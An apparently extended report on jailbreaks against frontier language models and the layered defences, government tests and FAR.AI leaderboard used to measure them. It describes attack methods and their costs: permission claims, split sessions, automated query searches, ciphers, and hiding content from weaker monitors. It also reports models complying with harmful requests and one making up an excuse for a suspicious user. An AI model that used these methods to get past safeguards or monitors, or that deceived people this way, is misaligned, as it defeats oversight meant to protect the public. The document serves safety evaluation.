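When an account looks suspicious, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, restrict what it can do or invite its owner to apply for vetted access, instead of banning it immediately. The company also trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for users it considers high-risk. The model then refuses dual-use requests that it would answer for most people. The layers therefore reinforce one another, because a failed attack makes the next one harder.

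OpenAI tested its enforcement process in 2025 on two days of red-teamers' traffic. The system flagged every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. That is encouraging, but the red-teamers were attacking as hard as they could. The trial didn't measure how often the process would catch a patient attacker or ban an innocent user.

### Where account enforcement falls short

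A banned user can open another account. OpenAI has measures against this but hasn't published how well they work. Criminals can also use other people's accounts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some hackers appeared to be using stolen company accounts and access tokens. Banning a stolen account hurts the company that owns it, while the hacker can move to another. An attacker who perfects a jailbreak on a freely downloadable model may also need so few tries on a commercial model that no pattern appears in the account's activity.

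Linking conversations also requires records of them, and OpenAI has promised not to retain some customers' data. Its monitor for agents that exceed their instructions can't connect certain requests that arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. Reviews for misuse presumably have similar gaps. Enforcement is also harder when thousands of people use an app that sends all its requests through one account. Developers can attach an identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

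OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool". False accusations are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a review system flags 95% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. Among 10 million accounts, it would flag 95 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers, so automatic bans would be unjust even with a detector this good. Virologists and security researchers would be overrepresented among the innocent people flagged.

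OpenAI offers such users vetted access. Organisations that pass checks on their identity and intended use can get help with dual-use biology, although monitoring continues. OpenAI has published more figures for the equivalent scheme in cybersecurity. Under its normal safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% with vetted access. That difference makes a vetted account worth stealing, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

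### Repair as a layer

OpenAI doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it also tries to limit how long each one works. It looks for new jailbreaks in its own traffic and on social media, and pays approved researchers to find them. In its biology bug bounty, a researcher has to get through a series of steps with a single jailbreak strategy. A response team reproduces the attack, checks why the safeguards missed it, and changes the filters or retrains the model.

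Repairs can be quick. SecureBio reported the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated model refused every request on the task. However, this repair happened before release, when OpenAI was already preparing the model for launch.

Fixing jailbreaks quickly matters most when the attacker's project is long. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks and the company fixes every jailbreak two weeks after its first use. The attacker then needs six jailbreaks instead of one, and each search for a new one gives the company another chance to notice the attacker. This works only if the company learns of the jailbreaks.

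*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that AI companies make it needlessly hard to report jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. They object that most developers have no official reporting channel. OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for jailbreaks that concern weapons of mass destruction, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. These agreements can stop researchers from describing a flaw even after the company has fixed it, and may stop them from warning another company whose model has the same flaw. The companies also grade the reports themselves, by rules that researchers can't see.

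In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. They are right that a thumbs-down button is inadequate for reporting a weapons jailbreak, and a partial fix is worth having while the longer work continues. But retraining can also increase the number of harmless requests that are blocked, as Anthropic's quick fix for the Amazon technique did with coding requests.

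Anthropic has partly addressed the criticism. After the US government restricted Fable 5, the company opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks that anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies what they find, and may tell the public once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Reports are unpaid, and the channel doesn't cover biology. OpenAI relies on giving trusted testers unusual access, which helps them find flaws but leaves out people it hasn't chosen.

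Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the fix would help attackers. They propose letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after the fix, and eventually having an independent body receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company. Software security has had such a body since 1988. Even a general description could point attackers towards variants that the fix doesn't cover. That risk may justify longer delays than for ordinary software bugs, but it doesn't justify permanent silence.

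### What real attackers do

Criminals often need much less than the hundreds of queries, trained attacking models or months of skilled work used in the laboratory attacks in earlier sections. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of prompt logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed. The logs came from coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Most of the time the hackers claimed to have permission, such as by saying that they owned the equipment or were taking part in a security competition, and the model complied. Some also split risky work across sessions and files. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

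A man was using a model to build a system for emailing tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages resembled phishing. When he replied that they were former users of his website, the model accepted this without evidence and made up an explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. In another case, a user who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions sought help with a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to resist only after it had built the basic version.

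The sample is biased because careful criminals don't leave their logs exposed. Talos also gives no success rate, and it covers hacking and fraud, where the same request can come from a criminal or a defender. A claim of permission should be far less useful to someone asking for a biological weapon, since nobody has a legitimate reason to want one. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

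For ordinary cybercrime, the most valuable layers are probably those that check who the user is and what their requests would accomplish together. A better filter for disguised text would have done little against the people in these logs, who mostly didn't disguise anything. If a model can't verify a claim of ownership, the company can reserve the riskiest help for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, and compare other users' claims with their actions over several sessions.

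In biology, blocking dangerous answers as they appear has to come before account enforcement, because a ban can't take back instructions the user has already saved. Enforcement matters most for what the filters miss, and its value depends on whether OpenAI is right to assume that an attacker needs weeks or months of help. More capable models may give the same help in fewer conversations, which would leave OpenAI less time to notice the misuse.

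## Government tests of deployed safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly choose who attacks their safeguards and decide what counts as success. The UK AI Security Institute is a partial check on this because the same government team has attacked many companies' systems. The companies take part voluntarily and often give the testers more access than ordinary users have.

### A universal jailbreak in every system

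The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day, since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on research into more than 30 of them. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, though it doesn't say how many of these systems it tried to jailbreak.

The institute's jailbreaks reliably produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Some disguises that attackers used against Anthropic's classifiers had made the model much worse at science questions, and so perhaps less useful to them. The institute's results suggest that a skilled attacker can avoid most of that loss of accuracy.

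### From ten minutes to seven hours

When every system fails, a pass-or-fail test can't show whether protection is improving. The institute therefore also records how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, testing both with requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes, because the tester found and applied a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

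The institute credits the progress to extra layers, including better refusal training and classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. The testers attacked complete systems and adapted to what they found, so their results are some of the best evidence that layering helps in deployed products, though they don't show how much each layer contributed.

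The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". A comparison of two systems is too little evidence for that description. The institute doesn't say that the same company built both, and it found large differences between companies' recent releases, so some of the 40-fold gap may reflect who built each system rather than when it was built.

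Luck could also affect a comparison of two single tests. Suppose that two systems are equally secure and that a tester is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of searching. The chance that the second system takes at least r times as long as the first is then

1 ÷ (1 + r)

For r = 42, the ratio of seven hours to ten minutes, the chance is about 2%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. For r = 3 it is 25%, so a twofold or threefold difference between single tests is weak evidence. Real searches aren't this random, but the calculation gives a sense of how large a gap must be to deserve attention. The difference in the kind of attack needed is stronger evidence than the ratio, because a copied jailbreak worked on one system but not on the other.

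### Where the protection is

The 40-fold figure comes from biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said the institute took five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes to find one for other harmful content on the same model. Extra classifiers often cover only one subject, and a subject with few innocent uses is easier to defend without annoying honest users. Even within a subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

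Safeguards also varied widely between developers. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. The institute attributes this mainly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which products it chooses to give the best ones.

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. A straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Capability can even help the attacker, because the user and the model can converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Ball and colleagues' theorem relies on the same gap between model and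 monitor, which the government testers describe as a practical concern.

Models that anyone can download are the hardest to protect. Users can switch off any separate filter and cheaply remove the refusal training, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. Davies reported that such models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers can still leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked well on downloadable models of proteins, selectively removing the targeted abilities, but that further training might restore them.

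These differences limit what good safeguards on the leading products can achieve. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so other developers will eventually offer the same ability with weaker protection. The institute argues that strong safeguards still give society time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". In cybersecurity, this buffer may be short. The institute found in 2026 that recent downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

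The institute had not announced a second edition of its report by late November 2026, so its figures in hours describe systems released up to October 2025. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a newspaper report from May, gives one newer figure. Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is far longer than the 10 minutes Davies had given for harms other than biology, which suggests that OpenAI had extended strong protection to cybersecurity. But the article doesn't say whether the jailbreak was universal, and the two figures may come from different companies' systems.

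### What an expert hour measures

Expert time roughly measures how much skilled work a determined attacker needs to produce a working jailbreak. It can keep rising even if no system ever becomes unbreakable. Makers of safes similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it resists an expert with specified tools.

The measure depends on who the expert is. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it doesn't estimate how much longer. Its team had been attacking leading companies' systems for two years. As that team gains experience, it will beat the same safeguards faster, so a new system could look weaker than an equally secure older one.

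The time a test takes also depends on the testers' access. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that developers gave government testers deep access to their systems. This saves the time an outsider would spend working out how the defences fit together. It makes the test more demanding, which helps to find flaws, but work that takes the institute seven hours could take an outsider several weeks.

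Prior knowledge explains much of the 10-minute result, which didn't include the time somebody had already spent discovering the weakness. The same will happen with any new jailbreak that becomes public. If one person spends seven hours on a jailbreak and 100 people use it, the average time is about four minutes each. Expert hours therefore measure the time the first break takes, and how quickly the company repairs the weakness determines how many people benefit from that work.

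Automation makes human hours harder to interpret. The Star describes a model that refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture at home. The red team then used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and the model eventually gave a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. Such a program can run unattended, so the expert hours would fall even if the number of attempts and the computing bill went up. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) avoids part of this problem by estimating the attacker's cost in dollars.

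The hours attackers spend in different tests aren't comparable. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. That total combines the work of many people with mixed skills and no special access, so comparing it with the institute's seven hours doesn't show that one system is hundreds of times safer.

The institute's timing comparison also scored only whether the model complied with harmful requests, not whether its answers were correct or whether a novice could have followed them. A system that takes seven hours to jailbreak could then give either useless advice or advice that works.

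These are versions of a general problem with red-teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that failing to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, particularly when the testers had little access or few resources. It adds that results can change with the team's make-up, instructions and tools, and with the number of rounds of attack. A figure in expert hours should therefore come with a description of all of these. The institute gives some of this information but withholds the systems' names, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the test.

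### Patterns across many queries

In February 2026 researchers at the institute reported a fully automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against leading companies' deployed classifiers.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, the attack is hard to stop within any single exchange, but the attack program triggers the classifiers many times while it searches. Its researchers conclude that companies need to supplement checks on single exchanges with "batch-level monitoring", which looks for patterns across many queries.

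Counting flags across all accounts can reveal an attack that a limit on each account misses. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary messages. A million ordinary messages will produce about 1,000 flags, and chance will rarely change that by more than 100. Now suppose an attacker's program sends 10,000 queries and triggers the filter on half of them. If the attacker spreads the queries over 2,500 accounts, each account gets two flags on average, and most would escape a rule that closes accounts after several flags. But the company would record about 6,000 flags in total instead of 1,000.

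A patient attacker could spread the same 5,000 flagged messages over the time the company takes to handle a billion messages. They would then raise the total number of flags by only 0.5%, which normal changes in traffic could easily hide. Prompts from one search are likely to resemble each other, so the company would have to group flagged messages by similarity and look for groups that keep changing slightly. That is harder than counting flags, and it would also pick up students whose teacher set the whole class the same awkward question.

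Many of the flags appear before the attacker succeeds, as in Lakera's password game, but they help only if the company acts on them in time. A company that reviews its logs once a month may learn of the search long after the attacker has finished.

Testers ought to record how many queries the classifier flags before the first successful jailbreak, and it would be useful to publish that figure alongside expert hours. A search that triggers thousands of flags can succeed if nobody acts on them, but the same jailbreak might never have been found if the company had stopped the search after the first 200. A test that leaves out monitoring can therefore underrate a well-run service, and assuming perfect monitoring will overrate a careless one.

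Testing the monitors is also difficult. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a case study in which the choice of attack policy (how the simulated attacker behaves) could undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. For example, a monitor that catches a clumsy simulated attacker may miss one that stops when it is likely to be caught.

### The American counterpart

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does similar work. Whittaker reports that in 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary collaborations in which CAISI and the UK institute evaluated their safeguards and helped strengthen them.

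The two agencies have also published joint results, but these do not always measure safeguards. In 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. That assessment did not test how hard the model's safeguards are to beat. For a model that people can download, ability is arguably more important to measure, because a user who wants to remove the safeguards usually can.

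### What official guidance asks for

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers". They present it as a response to evidence, similar to the institute's, that attacks have become harder but still sometimes succeed.

The definition is not binding, and the report makes no policy recommendations. The report also includes independence in its definition of defence in depth but gives developers no guidance on how to check for it. This is a serious gap because safeguards that a company describes as separate layers can share most of their weaknesses, as the four output filters in Luo and Han's tests did against one attack.

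Bengio and colleagues' comparison with infectious disease is more helpful than the definition. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes, but they work in different ways, so one failure doesn't cause the others. They extend the idea beyond the model to screening DNA orders and controlling materials for a biological attack, such as laboratory reagents. A jailbreak that gets past a refusal-trained model and two classifiers doesn't help an attacker pass a DNA supplier's screening. Layers that an attacker can't bypass by rewording a prompt are probably as close to independent as layers can get, although they do little against harms that need no materials, such as hacking.

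The European Union's guidance has more legal weight. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter applies to developers of the models that pose the largest risks. Companies that sign it commit to "appropriate safety mitigations along the entire model lifecycle", so that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Code, these measures should also be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking.

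The Code helps companies follow the EU's AI Act, which is law. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to comply with the Act in some other way. The European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations outside Europe too.

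Several of the Code's requirements fit the test results well. Signatories must keep checking whether their safeguards work, and must consider the whole system around a model because that system affects how well the safeguards work (Samwald and colleagues). They must also review their safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think their safeguards have become "materially less effective" and that this undermines the framework. A published attack that defeats a company's classifiers could well be such a reason.

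The commitment on safeguards still doesn't require evidence that layers fail independently. It sets acceptable risk as the goal and leaves each company to choose the number of layers and argue that they are enough. This flexibility has advantages, because a rule requiring three layers would reward companies for adding a useless one. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compares the Code with the companies' own frameworks. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

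A company could reply that it doesn't need to prove independence if testers attack the complete stack, because such a test measures directly how often all the layers fail together. That is right for common failures, and it is what the UK institute does. It doesn't work for very rare ones. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is about

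3 ÷ n

To show that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, testers would need to see about three million good attempts fail in a row. Anthropic's newest classifiers faced 198,000 attempts. A company could calculate the same one-in-a-million rate by assuming three independent layers that each miss 1% of attacks. The rarer the failure a company claims, the more its case depends on evidence that the layers are independent, and neither document explicitly calls for that evidence.

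That evidence fits naturally in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The UK institute published an example safety case for misuse safeguards in 2025, and some companies' frameworks refer to safety cases. But Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

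## FAR.AI's search for remaining weaknesses in four frontier models

Companies choose the tests for their own safeguards, and the UK institute withholds the names of the systems it breaks. Neither practice helps customers or regulators compare companies' safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI, which had broken its own layered pipeline a year earlier, published a comparison that named the models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for *AI Security Leaderboard*. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok, and none for Claude or GPT.

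### From 67 parts to 1,500 attacks

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are ways of presenting the harmful request, 21 are additions meant to make the model more willing, 17 change the form of the text, and 6 continue the conversation after the first answer. The team rewrote most of them because companies tend to block the exact wording of a jailbreak once it has spread, but their filters may still miss a new prompt based on the same idea.

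Each attack has one way of presenting the request, any number of additions, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up. These limits still leave more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random and asked one experienced red-teamer to compose another 500. Both sets are spread evenly over the 23 ways of presenting a request, so the expert couldn't just refine a favourite.

The attacks covered 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the goals are requests for technical details that have little or no innocent use, with no purpose stated. The other half are less technical but openly harmful. Outside experts reviewed the technical half and disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives goals, because industry and teaching use much of the same knowledge.

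Trying every attack on every goal would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so FAR.AI searched in three stages. It scored each attack separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Goals per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

An attack that passes the last stage works on at least 75% of a domain's goals, which is FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak. Stage 1 needs only 60,000 conversations per model and should lose few good attacks, because an attack that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of working on at least four of eight.

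### Hundreds for two models, none for the others

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert did better mostly by leaving out parts that added nothing or made an attack worse. Both searches found largely the same weak domains on each model, and their success rates had a correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore lets a developer find where a model is weak with few resources, but it greatly understates how vulnerable the model is to a skilled attacker.

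Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had no universal jailbreaks. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other four domains.

FAR.AI also ran the check that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for, sending each of the 360 goals ten times as a plain request with no attack. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer for 15 goals, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol for one each, and Claude Fable 5 for none. Repetition therefore explains very little of the attacks' success. The GPT-5.6 Sol result also shows that a model with no known universal jailbreak can still occasionally give a harmful answer.

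### The price of a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are what the team spent on queries to each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker takes the attacks in random order and tries each on eight goals. Any attack that works on at least half of them gets a longer test of 103 tries in all. That is enough to distinguish, most of the time, an attack that works on 85% of goals from one that works on only 75%. The attacker stops at the first one that passes. Roughly,

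cost = price per try × tries per attack × attacks tested before one passes × correction for near-duplicates

If a share s of attacks survives the short test, the average number of tries per attack is

8 + s × (103 − 8)

When s is 10%, this comes to 17.5 tries instead of 103. For chemical weapons on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the short test lowers the attacker's estimated cost from about $3,300 to $307.

Timm and colleagues correct for overlap because ten successful attacks may be ten versions of one idea. They measure the overlap between two attacks as the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. Suppose two equally successful attacks have four parts each and share three. Together they have five distinct parts, so the overlap is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. The two then count as 2 ÷ (1 + 0.6), or 1.25 attacks, and the estimated cost rises by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6.

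Both ways of calculating cost rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives cyberattacks as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. By the more careful estimate, a cyberattack jailbreak cost $206, the most of the four domains in which Grok failed. The difference may be because many of the cyberattack jailbreaks resembled one another or only just passed. The post also overstates when it says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

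These prices leave out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit and the cost of replacing accounts that a company closes. They also depend on what each company charges for its model, so a company that doubled its prices would appear twice as secure. The number of universal jailbreaks per 1,000 random attacks doesn't depend on pricing, so it is a better basis for comparing safeguards.

### What zero in 1,000 leaves open

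If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the 3 ÷ n rule gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of combinations would pass FAR.AI's test. With 100 million combinations, 300,000 could still work. The expert's 500 attacks also failed, which makes so many successes less likely, but the rule doesn't apply to those attacks because they weren't a random sample.

Timm and colleagues use the same rule to estimate that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,200 to find. The figure is identical for every model and domain in which the search found nothing. It reflects where the test stopped, so it can't show which of the two models is stronger. Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. That claim is too strong because the calculation gives an average cost. If 0.3% of combinations worked, about one attacker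 in ten would succeed after spending a tenth of the average.

The automated judge also adds uncertainty. It scored answers on how fully they complied, how relevant they were and how much of the expected harmful content they contained. FAR.AI's red-teamers checked the judge by labelling 600 answers by hand. It had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks.

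The judge's false-positive rate is far too low to produce hundreds of false universal jailbreaks, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are reliable. Its false-negative rate makes the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If the judge's mistakes were spread evenly, an attack that truly worked on 75% of goals would score only about 58%, and one would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of true jailbreaks, so even an attack that always worked would average about 67% and usually miss the threshold. The mistakes can't be spread quite so evenly, since ten biology attacks did pass on Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal biology jailbreaks on a model is weaker evidence than it seems.

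Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. That is reasonable for Gemini and Grok, because the judge missed about a quarter of jailbreaks on each. Its miss rate for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is unknown. The labellers examined 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and at first marked five of GPT-5.5's as jailbreaks, all of which the judge had missed. A second, blind review rejected all five, so there were no true jailbreaks to test the judge on.

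FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, the largest gap in its coverage, because running a separate search against each live model would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Nasr and colleagues' retest of published defences showed how much more effective adaptive attacks can be than fixed ones. The zeros for Claude and GPT therefore apply only to attacks fixed in advance and delivered in ordinary chats. The team didn't test the models as agents.

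FAR.AI also didn't measure false positives. In July, when Claude Fable 5's filters were still close to their broadest, they rejected all 360 harmful goals before the team applied any jailbreak. The leaderboard can't show how much of Fable 5's perfect result came from filters so broad that they also blocked requests it should have answered.

### Other searches of the same models

Other testers found jailbreaks in models that had none in FAR.AI's test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the week before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, described the company's safeguards as its "most robust yet". According to the security company Penligent, the UK AI Security Institute had nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. OpenAI may have fixed them before FAR.AI's test. Even if it hadn't, FAR.AI's program could have missed them, because it didn't adapt its attacks to the system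 and the institute's experts do.

A different list of attacks can also change the result. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, reports in *One jailbreak made headlines* that it has 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, but 0DIN presumably doesn't require a jailbreak to work on 75% of weapons questions, so the totals measure different things. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because 0DIN had to stop when Anthropic suspended the model in June. Still, the drop from 91 to 11 within 0DIN's own list suggests real improvement.

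SecurityWeek reported that in June a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak. Claims like this are harder to assess because screenshots can show that a model gave certain answers, but not how many requests failed or whether the answers went beyond what the model would have said without a jailbreak.

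All four companies have released newer models since July, and rankings have already changed. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last, which agrees with FAR.AI. F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, so xAI's poor result in July is no guide to its later models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The chance of getting help with chemical weapons is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on Gemini, or about 50 on GPT, for an even chance of at least one success.

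### How useful a jailbroken answer is

FAR.AI's judge checked whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct. As the disguises used against Anthropic's classifiers showed, a jailbreak can make a model less accurate. Kristina Nikolić and colleagues measured this effect in 2025 and called it the "jailbreak tax". Researchers usually express it as

relative loss = (score without a jailbreak − score with it) ÷ score without a jailbreak

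Under one of the attacks on Anthropic's paired classifiers, Claude Opus 4's score on science questions fell from 74% to 49%, a relative loss of 34%.

Jailbreaks reduce performance less as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on a range of Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its score, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference arose because the weaker model often couldn't work out what the disguised question was.

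The loss also depended on the task and the attack. It averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt tended to cause larger losses.

The most important result for layered defences comes from the UK institute's automated attack, which got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifier and lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. Comparing versions of the attack, Zhu and colleagues found no trade-off between evading the classifier and preserving the quality of the answers. In FAR.AI's 2025 pipeline, by contrast, getting past the filters had made the attack less effective on the model, but developers can't count on that happening with a better attack.

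Timm and colleagues slightly overstate this work when they cite it as showing that the performance loss disappears as models become more capable. Some complicated ciphers still reduce the Claude models' scores by about a third, and the average loss was 40% in a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect substitute for the long practical work of making a weapon. But the attacker chooses the jailbreak, so the smallest loss matters more than the average. Zhu and colleagues are right to advise companies not to rely on the loss in their safety cases, and their advice is more credible because it makes their own employer's safety case harder to argue.

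### The Minimal Standard

Along with its results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the 67 techniques reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of causing mass casualties. A model that fails is open to attacks that competitors already block with methods they have publicly described, but passing doesn't show that a model is secure.

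FAR.AI recommends several layers for reaching the standard. Most also appear in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems: input and output filters that take account of the whole conversation, activation probes, and training that puts the developer's instructions above the user's. It also recommends monitoring the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A user can ask for an answer in code to get it past an output filter. But the reasoning is hidden from the user and doesn't have to follow the user's style instructions, so the harmful content may appear there in plain words.

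The evidence suggests but does not prove that layers explain the results. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's system rejected a plain harmful request before the model produced any text. Such early rejections usually indicate a separate filter. The table shows these rates, averaged over the two kinds of goal, alongside the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: rejected | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: rejected | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
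|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

For both models, random search failed only in biology, the one domain where most requests were rejected at the outset. Even allowing for the judge's weakness in biology, this looks like the effect of filters that the two companies had installed only for that domain. A filter that catches only some requests seems to do little, since chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok despite a 39% rejection rate.

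GPT-5.6 Sol complicates the explanation because its system rejected only about 1% of chemical requests and 8% of explosives requests at this stage, yet no attack was universal in either domain. Refusal training or checks on the answer must have stopped the attacks that got through. The leaderboard covers only four models from four companies, so it can't separate the value of each layer from that of better training. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of repeated testing and repair, which began when Anthropic and OpenAI deployed their layered systems in mid-2025. That fits what both companies have published about their revisions.

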